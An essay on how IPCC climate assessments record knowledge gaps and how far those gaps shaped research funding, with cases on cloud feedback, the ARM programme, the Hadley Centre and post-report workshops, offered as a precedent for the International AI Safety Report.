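# IPCC Assessments and Climate Research Funding as a Precedent for AI Safety Reports

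## What the IPCC may say, and how its reports record what is not known

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published research on climate change for the world's governments. It does no research of its own and may not tell governments which policy to adopt. It publishes its main product, the assessment report, every five to seven years. The fourth appeared in 2007, the fifth in 2013–14 and the sixth in 2021–23, and the seventh is under way. Each report describes what the evidence supports and identifies knowledge gaps, which are questions that the published evidence cannot yet answer or answers only with low confidence. Public agencies that pay for research have sometimes designed funding programmes around these gaps and sometimes have not.

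Funders of AI research now face a similar choice. The International AI Safety Report is an expert assessment of general-purpose AI that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit. Like the IPCC's reports, it names open questions and leaves policy to governments. How useful the climate precedent is to the AI report's readers depends on who turned a gap in climate knowledge into a research question, how long that took, and whether the IPCC's report was the cause. The first step is to see how a gap gets into an IPCC report.

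### A panel of governments, a report by scientists

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the Panel in 1988. An earlier advisory group, from 1986, was small and short of money, and Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, judge that it was arguably too distant from policymaking to be effective. Several parties, including competing US government departments, also wanted governments to oversee such consequential findings. The Panel's members are countries, but thousands of scientists volunteer their time to write its reports in each cycle.

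The WMO's decision to create the Panel gave as one reason a need to "promote research aimed at closing the gaps" in the ability to understand and predict the climate. Târziu (2024), *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?*, reproduces the decision. (Two of the paper's five peer reviewers did not approve it, but the quotation comes from a history by Bert Bolin, the Panel's first chairman.) The WMO and its partner then gave the Panel the tasks of assessing the science, assessing the impacts and formulating response strategies. Promoting research was not among them.

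The IPCC has three Working Groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways of cutting emissions. The Panel elects its chair and two co-chairs for each group from candidates nominated by governments. Hicks and Ward note that one co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. For *Inside the IPCC*, O’Reilly, Vardy and colleagues attended twelve author meetings and held more than 200 interviews during the sixth cycle. They found mostly physical scientists in Working Group I, a mix of social and physical scientists in Working Group II, and mainly quantitative social scientists and engineers in Working Group III.

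### The rule on neutrality

The *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, which date from 1998, define the Panel's role as assessing information relevant to human-induced climate change, its potential impacts and the options for responding (IPCC, 2013). They also state that "IPCC reports should be neutral with respect to policy", though reports may deal objectively with factors that bear on particular policies. A chapter can compare how a carbon tax and a fuel standard would affect emissions, but it cannot urge a government to pass either.

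The better-known formula, "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", does not appear in the Principles. The Panel used those words when it set the terms for the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001 Synthesis Report* (2001). The IPCC (2010) repeated them in a February 2010 statement, while the press was giving a lot of attention to an error about Himalayan glaciers in the 2007 report.

The IPCC's rules do not specify whether its neutrality on policy extends to research. None of the nineteen paragraphs of the Principles bars the Panel from recommending research or requires it to do so, and neither do the detailed procedures, which are in an appendix (IPCC 2013). The closest rule covers the Panel's workshops, where participants may recommend what they like, but the published proceedings must carry a notice that the Panel does not endorse "any recommendations or conclusions contained therein".

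IPCC reports have used this freedom in different ways. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2001: The Scientific Basis*, the Working Group I volume, phrased its research needs as instructions, such as "Understand and characterise the important unresolved processes and feedbacks". Its front matter advertised suggestions about gaps and "how these might be addressed". In 2013 the same Working Group listed "key uncertainties" without instructions. The Principles were already in force in 2001, so the neutrality rule cannot by itself explain the change.

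### From published papers to an approved summary

An assessment begins with a scoping meeting, where experts nominated by governments, observer organisations and the Panel's officers draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to go ahead and agrees the scope, schedule and budget. Governments can shape the content at this stage. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter on the Panel's dealings with its members, records that some governments have opposed references to "fossil fuel" or to the national pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement. If a topic is dropped from the outline, the report is unlikely to list the gaps in knowledge about it.

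The officers of each Working Group then choose the writers from lists supplied by governments and observer organisations, and may add other experts they know from published work. Coordinating lead authors are responsible for a chapter, lead authors write its parts, and both may recruit contributing authors for specific passages. Under the procedures, the writers should represent a range of scientific views and regions, with a balance of men and women and some people who have never worked on an IPCC report.

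IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed papers and may use reports from governments, industry or research institutes if they check the quality themselves. They may not use blogs, broadcasts or private communications. To count, a study must also be submitted or published by a cut-off date. Târziu notes that for Working Group I's sixth report, papers had to be accepted by a journal by 31 January 2021, about six months before the report came out.

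The authors record gaps in knowledge during this reading and drafting. When they try to state a finding and discover that the papers are few or contradictory, they say so in the chapter. The procedures require them to record scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus, so disputes among specialists should appear as well.

Two rounds of review follow. Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and then governments and experts comment on the second for at least eight weeks. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered every substantive comment, and the Panel later publishes the comments and replies. A reviewer can therefore press for a statement about what is not known to be added or removed, and anyone can look up the exchange.

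Only the Summary for Policymakers, which is a few dozen pages at most, is negotiated line by line. The co-chairs oversee the drafting, governments send another round of written comments, and a session of the Working Group then goes through the text until the delegates agree. The IPCC calls this "approval". The long chapters behind the summary get "acceptance", which involves no line-by-line discussion between scientists and governments (IPCC, 2024). After acceptance, the authors may make only small corrections and changes that make a chapter consistent with the summary. The cover of the volume must carry the words "but not approved in detail".

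Most gaps are recorded in text that governments have accepted but never negotiated, so a funder who reads only the summary will miss many of them. The headline figures in the 2007 report, for example, left out new model results that pointed to a much faster rise in sea level than earlier assessments had, because the methods were recent and the authors could not agree on how far to trust them. Pearce and Mahony, who retell the case, ask whether numbers that reflected only what everyone could agree on served planners of coastal cities well.

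### How a gap looks on the page

The shortest way an IPCC report records what is not known is the phrase "low confidence". Working Group I uses two scales, confidence and likelihood, which the IPCC's *Technical Summary* defines. Confidence is a judgement, in words, about whether a finding is valid, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far the sources agree. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings, according to CCfCS's *IPCC AR5 WGI*, a set of briefing notes from Cambridge. The result ranges from very low to very high confidence. Likelihood is a probability that authors derive from statistics, model results or expert judgement. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent.

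The confidence and likelihood scales measure separate things. For example, one can have very high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Low confidence therefore usually indicates a gap in knowledge, but a low likelihood does not. A reader still has to check why confidence is low. More measurement may help if evidence is thin, but more of the same studies may change little if there are already plenty and specialists interpret them differently.

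A second form is a list of such statements. The Technical Summary of the fifth report's first volume has a section called "Key Uncertainties", with short entries under headings such as observations and the drivers of climate change. One entry deals with the carbon cycle, the exchange of carbon between air, sea, soil and living things. The Technical Summary states that reconstructions of past climates and computer models both "indicate that there is a positive feedback between climate and the carbon cycle", but that "confidence remains low in the strength of this feedback, particularly for the land". The entry cites section 6.4 of the report.

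A positive feedback here means that warming reduces how much carbon dioxide the oceans and forests absorb, so more of the gas stays in the air and causes more warming. Two lines of evidence agree that this happens. According to the passage, the size of the effect cannot be estimated with any confidence, and the difficulty lies more with the land than with the oceans.

The entry does not explain why the land is harder. Another page of the IPCC's *Technical Summary* reports that models disagree more about tropical land and that some do not yet fully represent processes such as drought and fire. A researcher who read both passages could ask how much carbon tropical forests lose in dry and burning years, and whether the models reproduce that loss, but the list does not include this question. The entry also does not indicate whether satellites, field plots or better computer code would help most,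 or what any of these would cost.

Other entries in the section state the reason for the uncertainty. The GreenFacts copy assigns low confidence to changes in rainfall over land before 1951 and medium confidence afterwards, "because of data incompleteness". Money can only partly close this gap, since no one can now measure the rain that fell in the 1930s. A funder could pay people to find and digitise old weather records, which might help in some regions.

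Working Group II tends to describe its gaps within individual chapters instead. Chapters in its fifth-cycle volume had sections under headings such as "research and data gaps", which described in ordinary prose what was lacking for their topic or region. These sections allow more explanation than a one-line entry, but the gaps are scattered over a very long volume, and the separate teams that wrote them did not follow a common format.

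Special reports, which treat one subject between the main assessments, also have gap sections. *Knowledge gaps from the IPCC special report on the ocean and cryosphere* (Derksen, Adler, Collins and colleagues, 2022) explains that every chapter identified gaps, but word limits and editing kept the sections brief. (The cryosphere is the frozen part of the Earth: snow, glaciers, ice sheets and permafrost.) Derksen and colleagues organised a collection of twenty journal papers to treat the gaps at proper length. One paper starts from a mismatch in the report, which expressed very high confidence that near-surface permafrost would thaw but only low or medium confidence about how the thaw would affect water flows and the carbon in rivers and lakes. Another criticises how little the report covered the ocean below 200 metres. The collection is a useful middle step between an assessment and a research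 project, though it provides no money for research.

### Lists without rankings

Very few of these gaps are ranked by importance. The procedures give no reason for this, so the explanation has to come from how the work is organised.

Confidence terms describe the state of the evidence, not how much a finding matters. "Low confidence" can apply both to a minor trend high in the atmosphere and to a feedback that could alter the whole century's warming. Separate chapter teams also write up the gaps in knowledge, and the procedures include no step for comparing an aerosol gap with a drought gap to decide which should be funded first. Ranking gaps across Working Groups would require deciding whether a better forecast of rainfall in the Sahel is worth more than a better estimate of global warming. That depends on whose problems come first, which is the kind of judgement the Panel leaves to governments.

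The need for consensus makes ranking even harder. The Principles commit the Panel to "all best endeavours to reach consensus", and authors who agree that a question is open may not agree that a rival field's question is more open or more urgent. They also work in the fields they would be ranking, so a lead author who put her own specialty at the top would be advising on her own future grants. These are inferences, and the 2001 volume shows that authors can do more than list questions when they choose to.

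Scientific findings occasionally imply a ranking. The list that holds the carbon-cycle entry describes aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight and alter clouds, as the "dominant contributor" to the uncertainty in how strongly humans are pushing the climate. This passes as neutral because it compares the sizes of uncertainties, but a funder can infer a priority from it. The more deliberate rankings, such as those from the 2007 and 2014 surveys of IPCC authors, came from outside the approval process.

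### The quarrel over giving advice

The Panel was less neutral at first. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* describes Working Group III as a place to debate policy alternatives during the first cycle, from 1988 to 1990. Several developing countries objected because scientists from rich countries far outnumbered theirs, and they feared that others would use the Panel to settle the terms of climate policy. In 1990 governments moved the negotiations to a separate committee, which drafted the UN climate convention, and the Panel went back to assessment. Its neutrality helped make it acceptable to states that had reason to distrust it.

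Credibility is still the best argument for the rule against prescribing policy. O'Reilly and colleagues observe that the Panel gains credibility by claiming a clear boundary between science and everything else. Pearce and Mahony describe a trade-off in which staying on the science side may strengthen the Panel's scientific authority but make its reports somewhat less useful to policymakers. The rule also avoids a practical problem, since the governments that would receive policy advice also approve the summary line by line and could be expected to bargain over every sentence of the advice.

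The opposing case, that the Panel should give policy advice, has grown stronger since the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own emission targets. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist make this case in a chapter of the IPCC handbook that *Influence* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) introduces. They argue that governments already know there is a problem and now need help with how to change their economies. They add that the Panel's reports already have effects like those of advice. When most pathways to 1.5°C of warming include nuclear power or machinery for removing carbon dioxide from the air, readers will take this as support for those technologies, whatever the authors intended. They concede that few governments would gladly have an international panel evaluate their policies.

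Ottmar Edenhofer, a former co-chair of Working Group III, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch take a position between the two camps. They want IPCC authors to map out several routes, with the costs and side effects of each, and leave the choice to others. Critics reply that deciding which routes to include also influences the choice, because people rarely take one that was left out.

Governments disagree about where science ends and policy advice begins. Mahony traces the history of a chart known as the "burning embers", whose colours deepen as risk rises with temperature. A US government reviewer found the 2001 version too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought it put the danger too high up the scale. During work on the 2007 report, a German reviewer wanted closer engagement with the 2°C limit then emerging in politics. In the approval session for the fifth report, Britain,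 supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the lines that marked temperature targets so that the figure would look neutral.

Research recommendations seem less contentious by comparison. Nothing in the Principles prevents them, and a call for more ocean measurements does not threaten any country's energy policy. But a list of research gaps can still direct attention and money if it names a gap in one technology and leaves out another.

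### How a gap becomes a funding call

The Panel has no research budget, so in most countries a national research funder, a public agency that distributes part of the government's science budget, pays for the research. Much of this money goes to proposals on subjects that researchers choose themselves. The rest goes through funding calls, which are published invitations to propose research on a stated theme, with rules and a budget.

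Staff at the agency usually start with a theme, which may come from a ministry, the agency's own strategy or scientists who have lobbied for it. The staff consult advisers, often at a workshop, and draft a scope that sets which questions the call covers, who may apply, how much each project can cost and how long it may run. A board or ministry approves the budget. Once the call is published, applicants have perhaps a few months to write proposals. Outside reviewers score the proposals, a panel ranks them, and the agency funds them in that order until the money runs out. It commonly takes a year or two to get from the first discussion to the first grant, and the projects then take several more years.

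This is slow relative to the Panel's calendar. A gap named in one report may lead to a funding call a year or two later, results three to five years after that, and papers later still. Even if nothing goes wrong, the work may only just meet the cut-off date for the next assessment, and some of it will miss that date.

The scope turns a gap into a research question. An applicant can budget and schedule four years of measurements in tropical forests during drought and fire, with a test of the models against the data, but cannot do so for "low confidence in the strength of this feedback". The person who writes the scope has to supply the place, the method, the timescale and the reason for choosing this gap over another, and the IPCC's text normally contains little of that.

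Staff can also cite an IPCC report in the scope of a call, which often helps because the name carries weight with the ministry that provides the money. The citation is weak evidence that the report caused the call, since the agency may have picked the theme years earlier and looked for support afterwards. De Pryck has argued that people claim direct causal links between IPCC assessments and government decisions without showing them, and claims about research budgets deserve the same suspicion. Better evidence would be a dated record of staff taking up a particular gap, or a call whose wording is too close to the report's to be a coincidence.

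## Cloud feedback, a gap named since the first report of 1990

Clouds offer the longest record for testing whether an IPCC report affected research funding. In all six of its assessments, the IPCC has named the response of clouds to warming as a main source of uncertainty about how far temperatures will rise. The United States and Britain both started large research programmes relevant to the problem at about the time of the first report, in 1990, so the dates do not fit a simple account in which the funding followed the report.

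### How clouds change the warming

Researchers compare estimates of future warming using climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. Doubling reduces the heat the planet loses to space by about 3.9 watts per square metre, and the planet warms until it makes up the difference. Each degree of warming makes it radiate about 3.2 watts per square metre more, so it would warm by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed.

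Other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and sea. These effects cut the extra heat loss from 3.2 watts to about 1.6 for each degree, which raises the eventual warming to about 2.4°C. Cloud feedback is the further change in the heat balance, per degree of warming, that comes from clouds. If *c* stands for it, then roughly

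warming from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.9 / (1.6 − *c*)

In 2021 the IPCC put *c* at about 0.4 and thought it very likely to lie between −0.1 and 0.9. The formula gives about 3.3°C for the central value, 2.3°C for the low one and 5.6°C for the high one. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, because it also weighed other evidence. An error in *c* changes the result more at the high end, where the divisor is small. This is one reason researchers have had so much trouble ruling out very high sensitivities.

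Clouds both cool and warm the planet, so even the sign of *c* was long in doubt. Low, thick clouds over the oceans mostly reflect sunlight, and if warming breaks them up, the sea absorbs more sunlight. High, thin clouds mostly trap heat, and they trap more if they rise as the air warms.

Climate models cannot calculate individual clouds. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Atmospheric Radiation Measurement Program Plan* (1990), most models of the time divided the atmosphere into boxes about 500 kilometres wide and stacked about ten deep. Halving the boxes' width and height would have taken sixteen times the computing time. Modellers therefore wrote rules that estimated the cloud in each box from averages such as its humidity, and the results depended heavily on the rule. In *CO2 and Climate: A Missing Feedback?* (1989), John Mitchell, Catherine Senior and William Ingram of Britain's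 Meteorological Office reported that their model warmed by 5.2°C for doubled carbon dioxide under one treatment of clouds, and by 1.9°C after they let the clouds' water content and brightness respond to the warming.

### The range from 1990 to 2021

The usual range is older than the IPCC. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney put climate sensitivity at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, largely from the results of two modelling groups. The IPCC's assessments have given these figures since:

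| Assessment | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| Second, 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| Third, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
| Fourth, 2007 | 2–4.5 | 3 |
| Fifth, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
| Sixth, 2021 | 2.5–4 | 3 |

The IPCC attached no probability to its 1990 and 1995 ranges. It calls its later ranges "likely", meaning there is at least a 66 per cent chance that the true value falls within them.

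In 1995 the last section of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, "There are still many uncertainties", included clouds. In 2007 the IPCC still described cloud feedbacks as the largest source of uncertainty. By then it had raised the bottom of its range for climate sensitivity to 2°C, but in 2013 it went back to 1.5°C, so steady spending had not steadily narrowed the range. Several teams had by 2013 estimated sensitivity from the warming measured since the nineteenth century and found lower values than the climate models gave. The IPCC could not reconcile the two sets of results and offered no best estimate.

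The IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity in 2021 owed a good deal to an assessment done outside the IPCC. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates climate research that national funders pay for, sponsored the work. Steven Sherwood, Mark Webb and colleagues published it as *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020). They estimated individual feedbacks from satellite records and from models fine enough to simulate clouds directly. They also used the measured warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the last ice age and of a warm period about three million years ago. For each body of evidence, they calculated how probable it would be at every possible sensitivity, then combined the results. A value that fitted the recent warming but not the ice age would lose most of its weight.

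Two changes in the evidence largely explain why the estimated range of climate sensitivity narrowed. Better observations of low clouds over the tropical oceans made it unlikely that clouds would offset much of the warming. Researchers had also learned that the pattern of recent ocean warming, with little warming in the eastern Pacific, favours reflective low clouds there. If that pattern fades, as most researchers expect, the warming measured so far understates what will follow. The low estimates that had troubled the IPCC in 2013 therefore became much less convincing. Evidence from ancient climates helped to limit the top of the range.

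Sherwood and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity at 2.6–3.9°C with 66 per cent probability. Under other reasonable assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3–4.5°C. A year later the IPCC used the same kinds of evidence, gave a likely range of 2.5–4°C and reported that uncertainty about cloud feedback had fallen by about half since 2013. But the latest climate models ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C, a wider spread than in the previous generation, and the IPCC declined to use that spread as its estimate.

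### The American cloud programme

The Atmospheric Radiation Measurement (ARM) programme was the largest American ground-based effort to address the cloud problem. Its instruments measure sunlight, infrared radiation, water vapour and cloud in the column of air above a fixed site, so that modellers can check their cloud rules against observations. The U.S. Department of Energy planned four to six such sites, the first to begin observing by April 1992, and expected the work to take ten years. By 2004 ARM was the department's largest global change research programme.

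The plan is dated February 1990. That month the IPCC's lead authors met in Edinburgh to discuss the first draft of their summary for policymakers (IPCC, 1990), and Working Group I did not finish its report until late May. *The ARM program in the Tropical Western Pacific* (2009) dates ARM's creation to 1989, so the IPCC's published report cannot have prompted the programme.

The department called cloud feedback "the single most important effect" in determining how strongly the climate might respond to human activity. It said that it had chosen the project after a review of the most critical gaps in knowledge, and that the "direct impetus" came from four comparisons of climate models. Stanley Grotch had checked four models against past weather and found fair agreement over continents but large errors over smaller regions. Wei-Chyung Wang had found that the heat budgets at the Earth's surface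 in three models differed from one another by as much as the full effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Frederick Luther and colleagues had found similar problems in the parts of the models that calculate radiation.

The plan gave most weight to a comparison led by Robert Cess of the State University of New York at Stony Brook. Simulating a doubling of carbon dioxide took a great deal of computer time, so Cess and his colleagues instead raised the sea surface temperature by the same amount in fourteen models and calculated how much more heat each simulated planet lost to space. The models agreed closely for clear skies, but their sensitivities differed by a factor of about three when clouds were included. The result, published in *Science* in August 1989, put a number on what had been a vague worry about clouds, so a programme could try to reduce the disagreement.

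Cess also connects the programme with the IPCC, as one of two lead authors on the 1990 report's chapter on processes and modelling, which drew on his comparison. The U.S. Department of Energy had sponsored that comparison and named it as a reason for ARM. The descriptions of the gap in the report and the programme therefore came from the same small group of modellers, so a close match in wording would be weak evidence that one led to the other.

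The assessment behind ARM was American. In 1977 the National Academy of Sciences called for a coordinated research programme on energy and climate. The department gathered some 75 scientists in Miami Beach, who listed gaps in the research and actions to fill them. Funding began the next year. In 1984–85, about five years before the IPCC's first report, the department organised a full review of greenhouse research. The review identified four needs, including reducing models' uncertainties about clouds and oceans. The funder commissioned the assessment, employed or paid many of the people who wrote it, and acted on the results. It still took about five years to turn the gap into a plan with sites and instruments.

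The US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates climate and environmental research across federal agencies, began in the same period. President George H. W. Bush asked Congress for about $1 billion for it in the 1991 budget, more than half of it for NASA. Congress gave the programme a legal basis in November 1990. In an account of ARM's design, Gerald Stokes of Pacific Northwest Laboratories wrote that the programme had ranked climate and the water cycle as its highest concern, and the role of clouds as the top priority within that (Stokes 1994). Government scientists had put clouds high on their list before ARM's plan appeared in February, so this ranking also came before the IPCC's report. It put one gap above the others, which the IPCC has rarely done.

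### The Hadley Centre

On its face, Britain's case is the best evidence for the IPCC's influence on funding. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, opened the Hadley Centre for Climate Prediction and Research on 25 May 1990, the day on which the IPCC's scientific report came out. The report had confirmed that warming would have serious and predictable consequences, Thatcher told the audience, and a wish for more accurate predictions was "why we are opening this Centre today". A minister later told Parliament that this speech was the government's response to the report, according to Hansard's *Climate Change*. (Hansard is the official record of Parliament.)

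The archives show that the money had come earlier. Thatcher announced the centre to the United Nations General Assembly in November 1989 (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The following month a minister put its expected cost at over £5.5 million for 1990–91 (Hansard, *Climate Modelling*). *Modelling and the Nation* (Mahony and Hulme, 2016) traces the idea back further. On 7 November 1988 a committee of British climate scientists met to respond to a speech by Thatcher on the environment. They asked for research to narrow "the wide range of current estimates" of warming and described the cost as a small insurance premium. John Houghton, head of the Meteorological Office, then went to the IPCC's first meeting in Geneva. Four days after it ended, he sent the Department of the Environment a plan for more observation and, above all, more modelling.

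The contract began at £5.7 million a year, a large sum for the Meteorological Office. Its entire research budget was £8–10 million, with perhaps a quarter or a third going to climate, according to Physics Today's *British Meteorological Office Spins Off Climate Research Center*. The prediction centre's annual funding was several times the £675,000 that the government gave as the full cost of its support for the IPCC's scientific assessment (Hansard (1990)).

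The IPCC's meetings and deadlines gave officials a reason to spend on the centre before the panel had published anything. Houghton told an interviewer who asked about the centre's origins that "the IPCC was key to that". He had become chairman of Working Group I and wanted a centre that could supply Britain's contribution. Civil servants also timed the centre's work around international negotiations. One noted that the government needed "a definite product by 1992 before any convention on climate".

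The same officials helped to decide what the centre would study. A former science adviser told Mahony and Hulme that the department preferred the Meteorological Office to the universities because the Office's staff were used to asking which questions were important, "as opposed to what were interesting questions". The department wanted simulations that showed warming year by year, and forecasts for particular regions. Neither the centre's announced main research themes nor Thatcher's opening speech mentioned clouds, and when she spoke in Geneva that November about the questions still open, she singled out the oceans. British modellers did work on clouds, as the experiments by Mitchell and colleagues show, but the centre won its funding on the argument that prediction was needed.

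### Research and the refusal of limits

Critics soon suspected that the British government was paying for research to avoid taking other action. At the opening, Thatcher offered to return emissions to their 1990 level by 2005 if other countries did their share, while other European governments wanted to reach that level by 2000. Mahony and Hulme quote leaked minutes in which an Energy Department official spoke of "the appearance of activity while postponing substantive action". But some of the officials who built the centre wanted its research to prompt action. The former adviser recalled that ministers would act only on strong evidence, and that a simulation of damage building up over time would have more "political clout" than a single figure for doubled carbon dioxide. Ministers and civil servants may have wanted different things from the centre.

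The dispute was sharper in the United States a decade later. On 13 March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four Republican senators that he would not regulate carbon dioxide from power plants and that he still opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries. He cited the cost and incomplete scientific knowledge. The IPCC had approved the summary of its third report on climate science two months earlier.

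In May the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences which parts of climate science were most and least certain, and whether the IPCC's summaries matched its full reports. Within a month, the Academy's panel broadly supported the IPCC's conclusions and said human activities were causing temperatures to rise. It also listed questions that needed work, including cloud feedbacks, aerosols and the natural uptake of carbon. On 11 June Bush announced the Climate Change Research Initiative, to study areas of uncertainty and identify priorities for investment.

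This is a rare case in which an IPCC report led, through a series of dated events, to a research programme. The report prompted the programme, and a national academy, answering questions from the White House, supplied the list. For the 2003 budget, Bush requested only about $40 million for the initiative, out of some $1.7 billion for climate science. In February 2002 he placed it, together with the existing Global Change Research Program, under a new Climate Change Science Program. Much of the combined programme was older work, including ARM. *Atmospheric Radiation Measurement Program Science Plan* (Ackerman, Del Genio and colleagues, 2004) called ARM one of the combined programme's key programmes.

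Environmental groups and many Democrats in Congress said the initiative was a way to delay limits on emissions, and they had some good evidence. In place of limits, Bush had set a voluntary goal of cutting emissions per dollar of economic output by 18 per cent in ten years, when official forecasts already showed a fall of about 14 per cent without any new policy. An Academy panel that reviewed the draft research plan in early 2003 found that it lacked a clear vision, timetable or measures of progress. One member, the ecologist William Schlesinger, told the *New York Times* that some of its priorities would have been cutting-edge in 1980. In 2005 the newspaper reported that Philip Cooney, a White House official and former oil-industry lobbyist, had edited drafts of government climate reports in 2002 and 2003 to play up doubt.

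The administration replied that the questions were real and that the Academy itself had just listed them. This is largely correct. The cloud problem was as open in 2001 as in 1990, and a government that had signed Kyoto would have needed the same research. The administration also revised its plan after the review, and in 2004 the Academy's panel judged the new version much better. The programme did not protect doubts from scrutiny. Its first synthesis report, in 2006, examined an apparent conflict between surface thermometers and satellites that sceptics had cited for years, and concluded that the two records no longer conflicted on the global trend.

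The research was sound, but it justified waiting only if some likely result could have changed the decision. In his June speech, Bush named no finding that would lead him to accept mandatory limits. The case for delay depended on the hope that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would be near 1.5°C, the bottom of the IPCC's range, but even that much warming would have been substantial. When the IPCC narrowed the range in 2021, it removed more from the bottom than from the top.

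## The stocktaking workshops after the 2007 and 2013 reports

International research programmes asked IPCC authors what researchers should study next at workshops in Sydney in October 2007 and Bern in September 2014, each held soon after an IPCC report came out. The White House had asked a national academy a similar question in 2001, about which parts of climate science were still uncertain. At both workshops, the authors turned short entries about uncertainty into more specific research needs. Neither workshop had research money to distribute, and any path from their recommendations to a grant is long and hard to trace.

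### Sydney, 2007

The WCRP organised the Sydney workshop with the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), which coordinates long-term measurements, and the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme (IGBP), which coordinated research on how climate, chemistry and living things affect one another. They first surveyed the 2007 report's lead authors in Working Groups I and II. For each gap in the two groups' technical summaries, they asked why the evidence was missing, what harm this did and how researchers could supply it. GCOS, WCRP and IGBP's *Future Climate Change Research and Observations* (2008) contains many of the answers.

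One gap concerned the oceans. The IPCC had only moderate confidence in its account of how ocean heat content and sea level varied from decade to decade, because ships and instruments had sampled so little of the water. Respondents added that readings from older probes did not quite match those from the newer Argo floats, which drift through the oceans measuring temperature and salinity. They said that, as a result, scientists could not say very precisely how much human activity had raised sea level, and climate models lacked good starting conditions. Among other things, they proposed keeping at least the existing density of Argo floats for more than fifty years. An agency can estimate the cost of doing so and see from the answers what would suffer without it.

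About 66 IPCC authors and other experts then met from 4 to 6 October. They agreed on twelve urgent needs, including a better understanding of ice sheets and rainfall, continuity of the main climate satellites, and better information about particular regions. They did not rank the twelve, but the summary of the survey separated work that could start at once, such as measuring the deep ocean, from tasks that would take ten to fifteen years.

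For most of the proposed activities, the participants named a possible lead, usually one of the international programmes. They addressed their advice to the three programmes' steering committees. They wanted, for example, a climate information system for decision-makers. They wrote that GCOS and the WCRP could play a major role in this, but that it "would require adequate new funding". They named no possible funder in that passage.

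The organisers acknowledged that many of the needs were already in the programmes' plans. They printed the survey replies unedited, and some contradicted the meeting's conclusions. One respondent thought the rush towards regional climate had no sound scientific basis. Another objected to adding complexity to models that still got the water cycle wrong. The participants nevertheless put better regional information on their list, along with a request for better ways to convey its limits.

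Sarah Doherty and 21 co-authors published the main results two years later in a journal article, *Lessons Learned from IPCC AR4* (2009), which numbered the needs and argued for each. On ice sheets, they cited measurements published after the IPCC's report, which showed Greenland and Antarctica adding more to sea-level rise than the report had estimated. They asked for an immediate joint effort to model the processes responsible, such as the way floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them. They also reported that models disagreed about how much carbon dioxide the feedback between climate and the carbon cycle might add to the air by 2100. The estimates ranged from 20 to 224 parts per million, at a time when the air held about 385.

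### Bern, 2014

After the 2013 report the WCRP repeated the exercise, this time with the IPCC's Working Group I. Thomas Stocker, one of Doherty's co-authors and by then co-chair of the Working Group, helped lead the steering committee. The Swiss environment office paid much of the cost. WCRP slides list 76 attendees, about half of them IPCC authors. The full workshop report, *IPCC AR5* (Sommeria, 2015), lists 79, about two thirds of them IPCC authors.

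When the organisers asked about research gaps in the 2013 report, the participants answered "emphatically: almost none", according to a summary by David Carlson, then the WCRP's director. Carlson was referring to subjects that the report had overlooked. The participants had much more to say about questions that science could not yet answer, and some doubted that more of the same work would help. The group on clouds and circulation reported that "in many ways, we have hit a wall". It argued that climate scientists had built their methods to establish whether human-caused warming was a serious concern. That question was settled, and the methods were less suited to new ones, such as what would happen to the monsoons.

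Before the workshop, the WCRP sent a survey to about 500 people, mostly IPCC authors and scientists from its own network. It received 46 replies. WCRP (2014) attributed the low response partly to a short deadline and a long questionnaire. About three quarters of the respondents were IPCC authors, and Working Group I authors outnumbered Working Group II authors by about two to one. Most respondents were going to the workshop, and most worked in Europe or the United States.

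The clearest ranking came from a question about what drives climate change. Respondents chose the most important of three uncertainties that the IPCC had listed:

| Uncertainty | Share ranking it first |
|---|---|
| Interaction between clouds and aerosols | 47% |
| Cloud feedback | 31% |
| Feedback between climate and the carbon cycle | 22% |

Those who chose aerosols argued that scientists must know how much warming the particles have masked to tell how strongly the climate has responded to greenhouse gases. Those who chose cloud feedback replied that it matters over every timescale and accounts for much of the uncertainty in climate sensitivity. Those who chose the carbon feedback worried that it could be abrupt, and that land-use policies were hard to judge without understanding it.

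Many respondents disliked the question. They said that two of the three options overlapped and that the IPCC's list left out other important uncertainties. They proposed adding future emissions of methane and nitrous oxide, the effects of deforestation and drought on vegetation, past changes in the sun's output, and the uptake of heat by the oceans. Climate models left out small volcanic eruptions and treated large ones too simply. In answers to other questions, respondents added soil moisture, permafrost, coastal processes, monsoons and El Niño. The WCRP's analysts found "no agreement at all" about what was missing from the IPCC's list on understanding recent climate change.

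A few respondents also felt that there had been little progress on projections of future climate between the fourth and fifth reports. The most common complaint about projections was poor skill in forecasting the near term and rainfall. In the part of the survey on the drivers of climate change, however, respondents saw significant progress, including on clouds.

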